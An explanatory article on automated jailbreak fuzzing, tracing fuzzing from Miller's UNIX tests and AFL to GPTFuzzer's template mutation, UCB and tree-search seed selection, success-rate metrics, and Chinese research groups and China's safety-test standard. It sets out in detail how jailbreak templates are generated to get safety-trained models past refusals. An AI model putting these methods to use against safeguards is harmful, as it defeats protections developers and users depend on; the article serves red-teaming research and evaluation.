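# Automated jailbreak generation and fuzzing by Chinese software-security researchers

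## What a jailbreak is and what fuzzing is

Automated jailbreak generation uses software to find inputs that make a language model answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Since 2023, much of this work has come from people trained to find bugs in ordinary programs. Many of them are at Chinese universities and companies, or work with people there. They have applied software-testing methods, above all fuzzing, to the safety training of chatbots.

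### Refusals, questions and templates

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Training on a very large body of text makes it good at this but does little to settle which requests it should decline, so developers add a second stage of training. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's responses and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If they prefer a polite refusal to working instructions for a crime, the model learns to refuse similar requests. Some developers also use separate classifiers to screen the model's inputs or outputs. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a passage that lists both kinds of safeguard and states that neither is foolproof.

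A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks take advantage of the fact that refusals learned in training are probabilistic. The model has no code that checks requests against a list of forbidden ones, and the same request can get a different continuation when the surrounding text changes.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that brought fuzzing to jailbreaks, splits a jailbreak prompt into a question and a template. The question is the prohibited request, and the template is reusable text with a slot for the question.

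For a harmless example, suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot and has trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The question is "Who is the murderer?", and the chatbot, if a customer asks it plainly, declines. A template has this shape:

> [A paragraph or two of surrounding text.] [QUESTION]

The template has worked if the chatbot names the murderer when the question is placed inside it. Keeping the template separate from the question lets a tester use it with other questions, such as "Does the detective survive?", without rewriting it. They can then score one template against a hundred questions, or store it and alter it later.

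Yu and colleagues sorted responses into four classes. In the bookshop example, a full refusal is "Sorry, I can't discuss endings". A partial refusal adopts the role or tone the template sets but doesn't name the murderer. Partial compliance names the murderer and adds a spoiler warning, and full compliance names the murderer without a warning. They counted both kinds of compliance as jailbreaks, because a response with a warning still contains the content.

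People wrote the early templates by hand and posted them online, but handwritten templates stop working as models change. Yu and colleagues showed one that worked on an older version of ChatGPT and failed on its successor, after an update that OpenAI said had improved refusals. Because there are many model families and each changes every few months, developers want a test they can rerun on every new version without paying an expert to write new prompts.

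### Where fuzzing came from

Software testers had met a similar problem decades earlier. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) trace *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* to a stormy night when one of them logged in to his workstation from home over a telephone line. The rain added stray characters to what he typed, and he was surprised that these characters crashed programs, including some basic parts of the operating system.

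Barton Miller assigned fuzzing as a project in his graduate operating-systems class at the University of Wisconsin in the autumn of 1988. The resulting program, fuzz, did little more than produce random characters. The team fed its output to 88 UNIX utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs. On each of the six systems they tested at any length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. Some of those systems had already gone through commercial product testing. One of the bugs came from the same programming habit that had created one of the security holes the Internet worm used.

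The standard of failure was deliberately crude. A program failed if it crashed or ran forever, and passed otherwise, even if its output was nonsense. The project's page at UW-Madison, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, explains that this standard made the method easy to automate and the results comparable across systems.

Later definitions are broader. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" beyond the expected inputs, and fuzz testing as doing so to find out whether the program violates a security policy. "Does not crash" is one such policy. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a run broke the policy. Under this definition, the program doesn't have to be a UNIX utility, and the policy can be "does not answer prohibited questions".

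Random characters seldom get far into a program. If a program first checks that a file begins with the right four bytes, nearly every random file fails there. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues write in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* that early fuzzers had a worse problem, because they detected only crashes and so could not tell when a random change got past such a check.

American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, dealt with this by recording the path a program takes as it runs. A modified compiler inserts counting code at every branch point, where the program can go one way or another. After each run, AFL can compare the jumps the program made with those from earlier runs. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of AFL's internals, reports a test on GNU patch that started from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing exercised 265 distinct jumps, while AFL's method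 exercised 2,597 over a comparable number of runs. That is the developer's own test on one target, but Fioraldi and colleagues tested AFL's design choices individually and found that its rule of keeping any input that triggers new behavior regularly found more bugs than other genetic algorithms did.

### The loop

Most fuzzers since then repeat the same few steps. The middle column below follows Zalewski's manual for *american fuzzy lop*, and the right-hand column shows the equivalent steps in a simple jailbreak fuzzer.

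| Step | AFL on a program | A fuzzer on a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds | A few small, valid files from the user | A pool of templates, often handwritten |
| Selection | Take the next file in the queue, favouring small, fast ones | Take a template at random, in turn, or by its past success |
| Mutation | Flip bits, add small integers, insert, delete and splice | Have a language model rewrite the template |
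| Execution | Run the program on the new file | Put a question in the slot and send the prompt to the target model |
| Feedback | Save the file if it causes a crash or hang; queue it if it reaches a new jump; otherwise drop it | Keep the template if the judge records a success; otherwise drop it |

A seed is an input chosen for alteration, the seed pool is the set of inputs it is chosen from, and a mutation operator is a rule or instruction for altering it. Mutation had to change most when researchers adapted fuzzing to language, because flipping bits turns a paragraph into gibberish. The same change to an image file often produces a slightly broken image file, which is what the tester wants.

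AFL and the simple jailbreak fuzzer differ more than the last row shows. AFL keeps a file that triggers new behavior even if nothing crashes, and many of these small novelties can add up to a crash thousands of runs later. The simple jailbreak fuzzer keeps only templates that have already succeeded. It discards a template that nearly worked along with a hopeless one, and gets the same information from both. Yu and colleagues took AFL as their inspiration, but their design is closer to the fuzzers of 1990 in what it can learn from a failure. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a conference talk on the same approach, listed coverage guidance as future work.

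### Where the comparison strains

Much of software fuzzing carries over to jailbreak testing. In both fields, a tester can find failures without a theory of why they happen, and a machine can do the repetitive part. Some of the institutions carry over too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have compared bounties for safeguard bypasses with the disclosure schemes that make ordinary software more secure.

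It is much harder to tell whether a jailbreak worked than whether a program crashed. Miller's scripts only had to look for a core file, which UNIX leaves on disk after a crash. For errors that don't cause a crash, Zalewski advises making the test program crash when they occur. For example, it can abort whenever two arithmetic libraries that should agree give different results. This works because the check is exact. Nobody can write an equally exact check for whether a response gives real help with something prohibited. A person or another model has to judge the response, and that judge's mistakes affect every published success rate.

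Progress is also harder to measure when fuzzing a language model. The programs that people usually test with AFL have between 2,000 and 10,000 discoverable branch points, so a tester can say which of them a week of fuzzing has reached. (Reaching a branch does not prove that it has no bugs, but a branch that was never reached has not been tested.) A language model has no comparable list of branches, because it performs essentially the same operations on each word, with different numbers, whether it is refusing or answering. When a jailbreak fuzzer finds nothing in a thousand attempts, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model is robust or the search tried too narrow a range of prompts. Researchers have proposed substitutes for branch coverage, with debatable success.

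The missing branches also make it hard to count distinct weaknesses. AFL treats two crashes as different only if the jumps leading to them differ in certain ways, which keeps it from counting one bug five hundred times. Templates leave no comparable trace, so a hundred successful ones might exploit a hundred different weaknesses or the same one a hundred times.

Jailbreaks and ordinary software bugs also differ in how they can be repaired. Miller and colleagues traced their crashes to particular programming mistakes and could send out a list of bugs with the fixes attached. If a program reads more characters than it has room for, a programmer can fix the bug by adding a length check to the line that does the reading. A model has no such line to fix, because its behaviour comes from data rather than from a programmer's logic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives this as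 the reason vulnerabilities in machine learning are often harder to identify precisely. For example, after the update had defeated the stale template, Yu and colleagues varied it a little, and it worked again on both the old version and the new one. Training had taught the model to refuse that text without removing whatever made the text effective.

Safeguards have improved since 2023, but the AI Security Institute still managed some form of bypass on every system it examined, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025).

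### Access, budgets and success rates

A tester's options for attacking a model depend on how much of it they can see. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a commercial chatbot does. GPTFuzzer is a black-box tool. With white-box access, the tester also has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would shift the output. Software testers call a fuzzer grey-box if it gets partial information from inside the program, as AFL does with its branch counts.

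The query budget is the maximum number of calls an attack may make to the target model. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues allowed 500 calls per question and stopped as soon as a template worked. Success rates should be reported with the query budget, because an attack with 500 tries at a question ought to beat one with a single try, regardless of which method is better.

The success rate itself, usually ASR for attack success rate, is the share of questions for which the judge records a success. If $Q$ is the set of questions and $S_t$ the set of those that template $t$ gets answered, the ASR of that one template is $|S_t|/|Q|$. Top-1 ASR is this figure for the best template. Top-5 ASR takes the five templates with the best individual scores, tries them in turn on each question and counts a success if any of them works:

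$$\text{top-5 ASR} = \frac{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup S_3 \cup S_4 \cup S_5|}{|Q|}$$

The union makes a large difference. Take ten questions and five templates, with invented results:

| Template | Questions answered | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| B | 4, 5 | 20% |
| C | 6, 7 | 20% |
| D | 1, 8 | 20% |
| E | 3, 9 | 20% |

Top-1 ASR is 30%, from template A. Together, the five templates work on every question except the tenth, so top-5 ASR is 90%. The top-5 figure is higher because the templates work on different questions, not because any one of them is stronger. If B, C, D and E had worked only on questions where A also worked, top-5 ASR would have been 30%.

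Real results can vary just as widely. Before any fuzzing, Yu and colleagues tried 77 handwritten templates with 100 questions on three models from 2023. On Vicuna-7B and ChatGPT, the top-1 figure was 99% and the top-5 figure was 100%, so the two measures barely differed. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with heavier safety training, resisted far better, with a top-1 figure of 20% and a top-5 figure of 47%. Together, the 77 templates jailbroke it on 54 questions, but 47 of the templates never worked. On average, 0.96 templates worked per question, or about 96 successes in 7,700 attempts (1.2%).

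So one grid of results yields 1.2%, 20%, 47% or 54%, each correct for a different question. The 1.2% applies to someone who pastes in a random template from the internet. The 20% applies to someone who already knows which template is best, and it probably slightly overstates how well that template works, because Yu and colleagues chose it using the same 100 questions they scored it on. Reaching 47% takes up to five queries per question instead of one, plus the 7,700 queries used to choose the five templates.

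## Which researchers the label covers

Three of the four people who developed GPTFuzzer worked at Northwestern University in Illinois. The fourth, Xingwei Lin, worked at Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment service Alipay. Whether GPTFuzzer counts as Chinese research depends on how one classifies papers, and the same is true of other well-known tools in the field.

### Sorting papers by affiliation

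Under the easiest rule to check, a paper counts as Chinese software-security research if at least one author lists an affiliation with a university or company in mainland China and the work comes out of software testing or systems security. The rule does not use authors' names, because a name does not show where a person works or what their nationality is. Papers do not state nationality either.

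The label covers GPTFuzzer because of Lin. Counting affiliations slightly understates Ant's role, since Jiahao Yu, the first author, lists only Northwestern but did part of the work during an internship at Ant, according to a footnote. *LLM-Fuzzer* has the same affiliations and footnote, and is the version published at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference.

MasterKey is harder to classify. In *MASTERKEY*, presented at another security conference in 2024, Deng, Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write jailbreak prompts. Five of the nine authors were at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, two were at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, one was at the University of New South Wales in Australia, and one was at Virginia Tech in the United States. NTU Singapore (2023) announced the work as a study led by its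 professor Liu Yang and didn't mention the other universities. I would call MasterKey Singaporean work with Chinese co-authors.

In *PAPILLON*, Gong, Li and colleagues built a fuzzer that starts without handwritten templates. The paper's first author was also at NTU, but most of the team was in China, with four authors at Wuhan University and one at Zhejiang University.

The remaining two cases are easy to classify. *JADE* (Zhang, Pan and Yang, 2023) altered the grammar of prohibited questions. All three researchers worked at Fudan University's System Software and Security Lab. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) altered the formatting that marks who is speaking in a chat. Five of the six researchers were at Tianjin University's School of Computer Software, and one was at Monash University in Australia.

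| Tool | Paper by | Authors in mainland China | Authors elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTFuzzer | Yu and colleagues | 1 (Ant Group) | 3 (Northwestern) |
| MasterKey | Deng and colleagues | 2 (Huazhong) | 7 (NTU, New South Wales, Virginia Tech) |
| PAPILLON | Gong and colleagues | 5 (Wuhan, Zhejiang) | 3 (NTU) |
| JADE | Zhang and colleagues | 3 (Fudan) | 0 |
| TemplateFuzz | Shen and colleagues | 5 (Tianjin) | 1 (Monash) |

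Sixteen of the 30 authors list a Chinese institution, and all five papers meet the one-author rule, which requires at least one such author. Requiring a majority of authors to be in China would exclude GPTFuzzer and MasterKey. Requiring the first author to be there would also exclude PAPILLON, leaving only JADE and TemplateFuzz. The one-author rule is the most useful for following how methods spread, since the groups work together across borders. It's a bad rule for deciding which country deserves the credit, because affiliations don't show who had the idea or did the experiments.

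### Security groups and language groups

China also has many groups in natural-language processing, the field that builds and studies software for human language, and some of them publish jailbreaks. Readers can't distinguish them from the security groups by affiliation, because one university or company may employ both. The lab's name and the place of publication help, as does the paper's subject classification. Shen and colleagues filed TemplateFuzz under "software security engineering" in the standard subject index for computing papers.

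Neither a researcher's lab nor where they publish is a reliable clue alone. Zhang and colleagues worked in a systems-security lab, but they filed JADE's preprint under computation and language and took its theory from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Tencent Zhuque Lab, a company security team, lists publications at both the hacker conferences Black Hat and DEF CON and the machine-learning and language conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL.

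The label usually applies to security groups that treat the model as a program under test and run some version of the fuzzing loop on it. JADE does this with grammar, so it counts as fuzzing even though it draws on linguistics. Zhang and colleagues also distinguished JADE from an older approach in which researchers train one language model to provoke another. They argued that this training can stall when the target model has good safety training. If the target refuses nearly every prompt, the attacking model gets almost no signal about what to try next, and the search may do no better than random fuzzing.

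This boundary is loose. MasterKey also relies on a trained attacker model, and it counts as a security paper mostly because the other half of its method comes from software security.

### What the groups carried over

Deng and colleagues used chatbots' response times to infer how some undisclosed defences worked, drawing on a parallel with web security. Many websites build database commands partly from what visitors type. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text that the database then runs as part of a command. If the site doesn't display the result, the attacker can make the database pause whenever a guess is correct, and then time the reply. Deng and colleagues cautioned that their account of the chatbot defences might not match the real designs exactly.

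Yu and colleagues borrowed both the basic loop and the approach to choosing the next template from software fuzzing. Earlier fuzzers had already treated seed selection as a search problem, using algorithms that weigh a seed's past success against how rarely the fuzzer has tried it.

The Tianjin group tested compilers and deep-learning software before moving to language models. A compiler rejects a badly formed program before most of the compiler's code has run, so testers learn to change one element of a program and keep the rest valid. TemplateFuzz takes a similar approach to chat formats. Shen and colleagues split a format into five structural elements and wrote a mutation rule for each. They also checked that the model still answered ordinary questions accurately, because an earlier attack that removed the whole format often made the model produce repetitive nonsense.

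That check improves the testing. A jailbreak that also wrecks the model's ability to answer is of little use to an attacker, so a tester who counts it as a success overstates the risk.

### What companies supply

Ant Group contributed a co-author and an internship to GPTFuzzer. It is unclear from the footnote whether Ant also provided computing power, data or access to its own models, so its role could have ranged from hosting the intern to supporting most of the experiments.

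Tencent's main contribution is AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source testing platform from its Zhuque Lab. The company set up the lab in 2019 under its Security Platform Department, and the lab reports that it has helped Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA fix serious vulnerabilities. In *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025), the lab put the number of preprints on jailbreak attacks at more than 700 by July of that year and argued that the risks had also spread beyond the models to the software that trains and runs them. It presented AI-Infra-Guard as its response. Jailbreak evaluation is one of five functions the lab lists in the project's repository, and the other four scan infrastructure, agents and their add-ons for vulnerabilities.

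The lab also says that DeepSeek, the Chinese model developer, "officially recommended" the platform. The DeepSeek badge in the repository links to DeepSeek's public list of software integrations, which looks like a weaker endorsement than an official recommendation.

Alibaba supplies models that researchers target. Shen and colleagues used its Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model to illustrate what a chat format contains. They did not need Alibaba's cooperation, because the company publishes the model's weights for anyone to download.

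This matters because a commercial service can lock a tester out. Deng and colleagues ran 68,000 queries in their first study of existing jailbreak prompts, but left out Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu, partly because repeated failed jailbreaks got accounts suspended. They also found few jailbreak prompts in Chinese and worried that translation would spoil the English ones. They tested Ernie only later, using prompts that their own model had generated.

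Zhang and colleagues covered far more Chinese systems: eight open models and six commercial services, including Baidu's chatbot and ByteDance's Doubao. They published sample test sets for the open Chinese models and for four commercial English-language ones, and invited readers to contact them for more questions. The public samples did not include the set for the six commercial Chinese services, which an outsider would need to check JADE's results on those services.

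Beijing Qihoo Technology, a subsidiary of the security company Qihoo 360, helped draft China's national standard on the safety of generative AI, as did Ant Group, Alibaba Cloud, Fudan University and Zhejiang University. The list of main drafters includes the names of all three JADE authors. The list does not give employers, so these could be different people with the same names, but that is unlikely because Fudan was one of the drafting organisations.

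### Question banks and the demand for tests

That standard describes something close to what a jailbreak fuzzer produces. It grew out of TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from SAC/TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260-003 supports the security assessment set out in China's interim rules for generative AI services.

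The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. In it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) define a risk test question bank as a collection of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". An appendix gives minimum sizes for three banks:

| Bank | Minimum size | What it covers |
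| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated content | 2,000 questions | All 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Harmless questions on topics such as history, customs, religion and health |

Providers should update all three at least once a month. The standard also suggests using the risk questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If the training works, those questions stop producing risky outputs and no longer fit the definition, so the provider needs new ones. A fuzzer can supply them far more cheaply than a team of writers.

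The link to jailbreak research is an inference from these clauses, though a fairly natural one. TC260-003 cannot explain how the research began, since GPTFuzzer and JADE both appeared in 2023, before the committee published it. But Zhang and colleagues had already based JADE's categories of harm on "the relevant regulations" and presented the platform as a third-party service to the industry. They also complained that existing benchmarks revealed little because models gave unsafe answers to too few of the questions.

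The standard also affects what counts as a prohibited question. Its first group of risks covers violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism and violence. JADE has a core-values category too. When Deng and colleagues compared the usage policies of four chatbot providers in 2023, only Ernie's explicitly prohibited content harmful to national security and unity. A success rate from a Chinese test set may therefore count political answers that an American developer never trained its model to refuse, so Chinese and American test sets are not directly comparable.

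The demand may be weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the appendix with the minimum sizes is "for reference" and the main text gives a question bank only as one example of a measure that providers may adopt. A fuzzer also doesn't help with the 500 questions that a model should answer, because those test for unnecessary refusals.

Providers also have a reason to avoid difficult questions. The standard requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of the listed risks. In JADE's 2023 tests, the six commercial Chinese services gave unsafe answers to an average of 77.5% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues had altered those questions to cause failures, and a provider that drew its sample from similar ones would have fallen far short of 90%.

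Outsiders would struggle to notice if a provider chose easy questions instead. The standard requires providers to disclose certain information to users, such as a service's limitations and a summary of its models, but not the question banks or test results. In *Translation Snapshot*, a December 2025 overview of China's generative-AI standards, CSET said it was unclear how far companies would follow them while rushing to build new models.

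## How template fuzzing works: GPTFuzzer

GPTFuzzer runs the fuzzing loop on handwritten templates. In each round, the program picks a template from the seed pool, picks one of five mutation operators at random, and has ChatGPT apply it. The judge is a small classifier that Yu and colleagues trained. A new template that succeeds joins the pool and can be mutated in later rounds. The loop continues until the query budget runs out or the run meets its goal.

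A run can target one question or many. With one question, the program stops at the first success. With many, it tries each new template on every question, and the template's reward is the share of questions that the target model answers. A template that works on 18 of 20 questions earns 0.9. The program adds any template with a reward above zero to the pool.

The 77 starting templates came from an earlier study, which had collected them from a website where people shared jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues left out templates that someone would have to rewrite for each new question. They converted multi-turn templates to a single turn so that each attempt used exactly one query.

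### Choosing a template to mutate

The simplest ways to choose a template are at random or in turn. Both try every template about equally often, including those that have never produced anything useful. If the program always chooses the template with the best record, it may keep reusing one that succeeded early by chance and neglect better ones it has barely tried.

Gamblers face the same choice with a row of slot machines whose payouts they don't know. A standard solution is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which adds a bonus to each machine's average payout. The bonus is larger for machines the gambler has tried less. Yu and colleagues wrote the resulting score as

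$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the seed's mean reward, $N$ is the number of rounds so far, $n$ is how many times the program has chosen this seed, and $c$ is a constant that sets the weight of the bonus. The program chooses the seed with the highest score.

Suppose that after 100 rounds, seed A has been chosen 40 times with a mean reward of 0.30, and seed B has been chosen 4 times with a mean reward of 0.10.

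| Seed | Mean reward | Square root | Score at $c=1$ | Score at $c=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 0.24 |

The program picks B at $c=1$, because four attempts are too few to rule it out, and picks A at $c=0.1$. The two scores are equal when $c$ is about 0.23.

UCB has a weakness when the pool keeps growing. A template just added to the pool has $n=0$, so after 100 rounds the square-root term in its score is 3.03, far above the terms for A and B. Unless $c$ is small, the program mutates the new template next, then that template's first successful child, and so on down one family. When Yu and colleagues drew the family trees from their runs, the UCB tree was extremely lopsided.

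### MCTS-Explore

GPTFuzzer's alternative is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs. The templates form a tree with an empty root. The human-written seeds are the root's children, and each successful rewrite is a child of the template it came from. To choose a template, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score until it reaches a leaf, a template with no children, which it then mutates. The score formula is the same as before, except that $N$ now counts visits to the parent. A new template is now compared only with its siblings, and the program reaches it only if all its ancestors score well.

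If the program followed this procedure exactly, it would never mutate a template again once that template had a successful child, because the template would no longer be a leaf. Each human-written seed could then have only a single line of descendants. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the program a probability $p$ of stopping at each template on the way down. With $p=0.1$ and a path three templates long, the program mutates the top template 10% of the time, the middle one 9% and the leaf 81%.

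They also reduced the reward for long paths. If a new template earns a reward $r$ above zero, the program credits every node on the path with

$$\max(r-\alpha L,\ \beta)$$

where $L$ is the number of nodes on the path, counting the root. The penalty $\alpha$ makes long lines of descent less attractive, and the minimum $\beta$ ensures that a success always earns something. In the version they published at USENIX Security in 2024, Yu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.2. Take a new template that works on 70 of 100 questions. If its parent is a human seed, the path has two nodes and the credit is 0.50. If its parent is three templates deep, the path has four nodes and the credit is 0.30.

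These settings often give good and bad templates the same reward. A child of a human seed earns the minimum of 0.20 whether it works on one question in a hundred or on forty. Yu and colleagues found that results on Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed fairly stable for any $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.5, the penalty is at least 1.0, which is also the highest possible reward, so every successful template earns the minimum. The search apparently did about as well when the reward reflected only whether a template had worked at all, not how often.

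### The five operators

All five operators are instructions to a language model.

| Operator | What it does | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generate | Writes a template in a similar style with different content | Adds variety to the pool |
| Crossover | Blends two templates | Adds variety and may combine their strengths |
| Expand | Adds text at the start | Changes the context but keeps the original |
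| Shorten | Condenses long sentences | Keeps the prompt within the target's input limit |
| Rephrase | Rewords every sentence but keeps the meaning | Tests whether small changes in wording matter |

The model that does the rewriting runs at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random each word choice is, so the same operator can turn the same template into many different ones.

Yu and colleagues graded samples of ChatGPT's rewrites from 0 to 3 for how well they followed the instructions. ChatGPT did best at shortening, averaging 2.73, and worst at crossover, averaging 1.63. Expand adds text only at the start because ChatGPT couldn't reliably insert it in the middle. GPT-4 could, but it took almost three times as long. How well ChatGPT followed an instruction had little to do with finding jailbreaks. In later tests, crossover was the most effective operator and shorten was the least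 effective.

### The tests on Llama-2

Yu and colleagues concentrated on Llama-2-7B-Chat because the best human-written template had a 20% success rate there, compared with 99% on ChatGPT. They allowed the fuzzer up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions on which all 77 human-written templates had failed. In a separate test, they allowed it 50,000 queries to find templates that worked across all 100 questions.

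They ran both tests with four sets of starting seeds:

| Starting seeds | Number of seeds | Resistant questions answered (of 46) | Top-1 ASR, all 100 questions | Top-5 ASR, all 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All human templates | 77 | 43 | 60% | 87% |
| Those that had worked at least once | 30 | 45 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 5 | 46 | 57% | 96% |
| Those that had never worked | 47 | 21 | 53% | 93% |

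In the single-question experiment, MCTS-Explore just takes the seeds in turn. A run ends at its first success, so until then every seed has a mean reward of zero, no new template has joined the pool, and the highest score always belongs to the seed chosen least often. If each question starts with a fresh pool, as the description implies, every successful template was one rewrite away from a human-written one. For 43 of the 46 questions, six or seven rewrites of each of the 77 templates were enough to find one that worked.

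The fuzzer had up to 500 attempts per question, while the human templates had 77. This may account for part of the result with the full set, but with the best five seeds the fuzzer needed only 22 queries on average. Rewriting a good template was more effective than trying dozens of others as people had written them.

The 21 successes with failed seeds are perhaps more interesting, because none of those 47 templates had worked on any of the 100 questions. Yu and colleagues suggested that some were too weak on their own and that the model's training had targeted others, but that all of them still contained usable techniques. For developers, a template's failure is therefore poor evidence that close variants of it will fail too.

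In the multi-question test, each new template used 100 queries, so the budget allowed 500 templates. The results don't support a ranking of the four seed sets. The templates that had never worked led to a higher top-5 figure than the full set, even though the full set included them. Yu and colleagues thought the large budget had let the weaker seeds catch up. Chance is another likely reason, since the order of the sets also changes between the top-1 and top-5 columns.

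The preprint's abstract claims success rates of over 90% on ChatGPT and Llama-2, even with poor seeds. For Llama-2, this is the 93% in the last row, a top-5 figure. The best single template from that run worked on 53% of the questions, far better than the 20% for human templates. But a reader of the abstract alone could easily think that one prompt worked over 90% of the time.

Like the 20% for human templates, the 53% is probably a little high, because Yu and colleagues chose and scored the templates on the same questions. A template with a true success rate of 60% will typically score about five points too high or too low on 100 questions, and choosing the highest of 500 scores favours templates that scored too high. Their transfer test used 100 new questions, but its templates came from a different run that targeted three models at once.

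### Which parts mattered

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out how much it contributed. Yu and colleagues repeated the 50,000-query test on Llama-2 with other ways of choosing seeds, and did so again for the USENIX version with new questions and five runs of each experiment. Each cell gives top-1 ASR followed by top-5:

| Seed selection | 2023 preprint | 2024 USENIX version |
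| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 37% / 55% | 34% / 56% |
| In turn (round-robin) | 29% / 59% | 29% / 57% |
| UCB | 55% / 81% | 54% / 82% |
| Plain tree search | not tested | 50% / 78% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% / 87% | 58% / 85% |

Using the record of past successes clearly helped. Random selection lowered the score by more than 20 points in both versions, and taking turns lowered the top-1 score even more. The advantage of MCTS-Explore over plain UCB is much less certain. It was about four points in the USENIX version, where MCTS-Explore's top-1 score had a standard deviation of three points between runs. Plain tree search did slightly worse than UCB, so the tree improved results only after Yu and colleagues added the random stops and changed the reward.

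The GPTFuzzer preprint tested each operator by running the fuzzer with that operator alone, while the USENIX version removed each operator in turn and ran the fuzzer with the other four.

| Operator | Used alone (2023) | Left out (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generate | 37% / 55% | 54% / 82% |
| Crossover | 47% / 72% | 52% / 79% |
| Expand | 39% / 65% | 51% / 80% |
| Shorten | 23% / 49% | 55% / 83% |
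| Rephrase | 32% / 59% | 56% / 84% |
| All five in use | 60% / 87% | 58% / 85% |

Crossover was the best single operator, at 47%. Shorten reached only 23%, barely above the best human template. Removing any one operator lowered top-1 ASR by two to six points, and for shorten and rephrase the drop was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The operators seem to overlap a good deal, so the other four can mostly make up for a missing one.

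Crossover and expand also produced the largest shares of the generated templates, about a quarter each. Both tend to make templates longer, and Yu and colleagues wondered whether safety-trained models are more vulnerable to long templates. They left that question open, and answering it would require a test that varies only template length.

### What changed between the preprint and USENIX

Yu and colleagues renamed the tool LLM-Fuzzer, but their most important change was a new set of questions. They sampled until they had 100 questions on which every human template failed, both on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on a newer ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. This lowered the human baseline on ChatGPT from 99% to 0%, which solved the problem with the ChatGPT results.

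With up to 500 queries per question, the fuzzer succeeded on an average of 96.85 questions on ChatGPT and 90 on Llama-2. With 50,000 queries for the whole set, its top-1 and top-5 success rates were 89% and 93% on ChatGPT, and 58% and 85% on Llama-2. The top-5 rate for Llama-2 is below the 90% advertised in the preprint, and the new abstract gives no success rates.

Surprisingly, the top Llama-2 scores changed by only two points, even though human-written templates could already get answers to 54 of the preprint's questions and to none in the new set. One explanation is that the questions the old templates failed on aren't much harder for a strong rewritten template.

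Yu and colleagues wrote that they ran each experiment five times. The average of five whole numbers has to be a multiple of 0.2, but the reported average of 96.85 is not. Several of the percentages have the same problem, so the averaging must have involved something the paper doesn't describe. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions. The text also mentions 50,000 mutations, but the set-up allows 50,000 queries, which is 500 mutations.

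The published algorithm has a simpler selection score. It drops the constant $c$, which fixes the weight of the bonus at 1, and divides by $n$ instead of $n+1$. For the two seeds in the earlier example, A would score 0.78 and B 1.62. Because the length penalty often reduces the rewards to 0.2, a bonus this large will keep the program on rarely tried seeds for a long time before past success has much influence on its choices.

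### Dependence on human seeds

Yu and colleagues changed their position on the human templates too. In the preprint, they listed the reliance on human seeds as the tool's first limitation, writing that new templates often share expressions and structures with the old ones, which makes it hard to find a new kind of attack. The limitations section of the USENIX version covers only the judge's mistakes. In that version, they argued that the new questions showed "minimal dependency" on human-written templates, since none of the templates worked on them.

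That argument is weak. Yu and colleagues picked the 100 questions because the templates failed on them. Many of those templates may work well on other questions, and the fuzzer still starts with whatever makes them work. The preprint's test with the 47 failed seeds is better evidence, because those templates failed on questions that weren't chosen for that reason.

Even that test shows only that the seeds don't have to work as written, not that the fuzzer could do without the ideas in them. Starting from ordinary paragraphs with a slot for the question would have come closer to testing this. A preprint run against Vicuna-7B gives a hint. Only one human template had failed completely on that model, so the fuzzer had to start from a single seed. The best new template reached only about 40%, even though Vicuna was the weakest of the three models. On ChatGPT, with three failed seeds, one new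 template reached 100%. Starting from one seed also rules out crossover, the most effective operator, until a new template succeeds, because crossover needs two templates.

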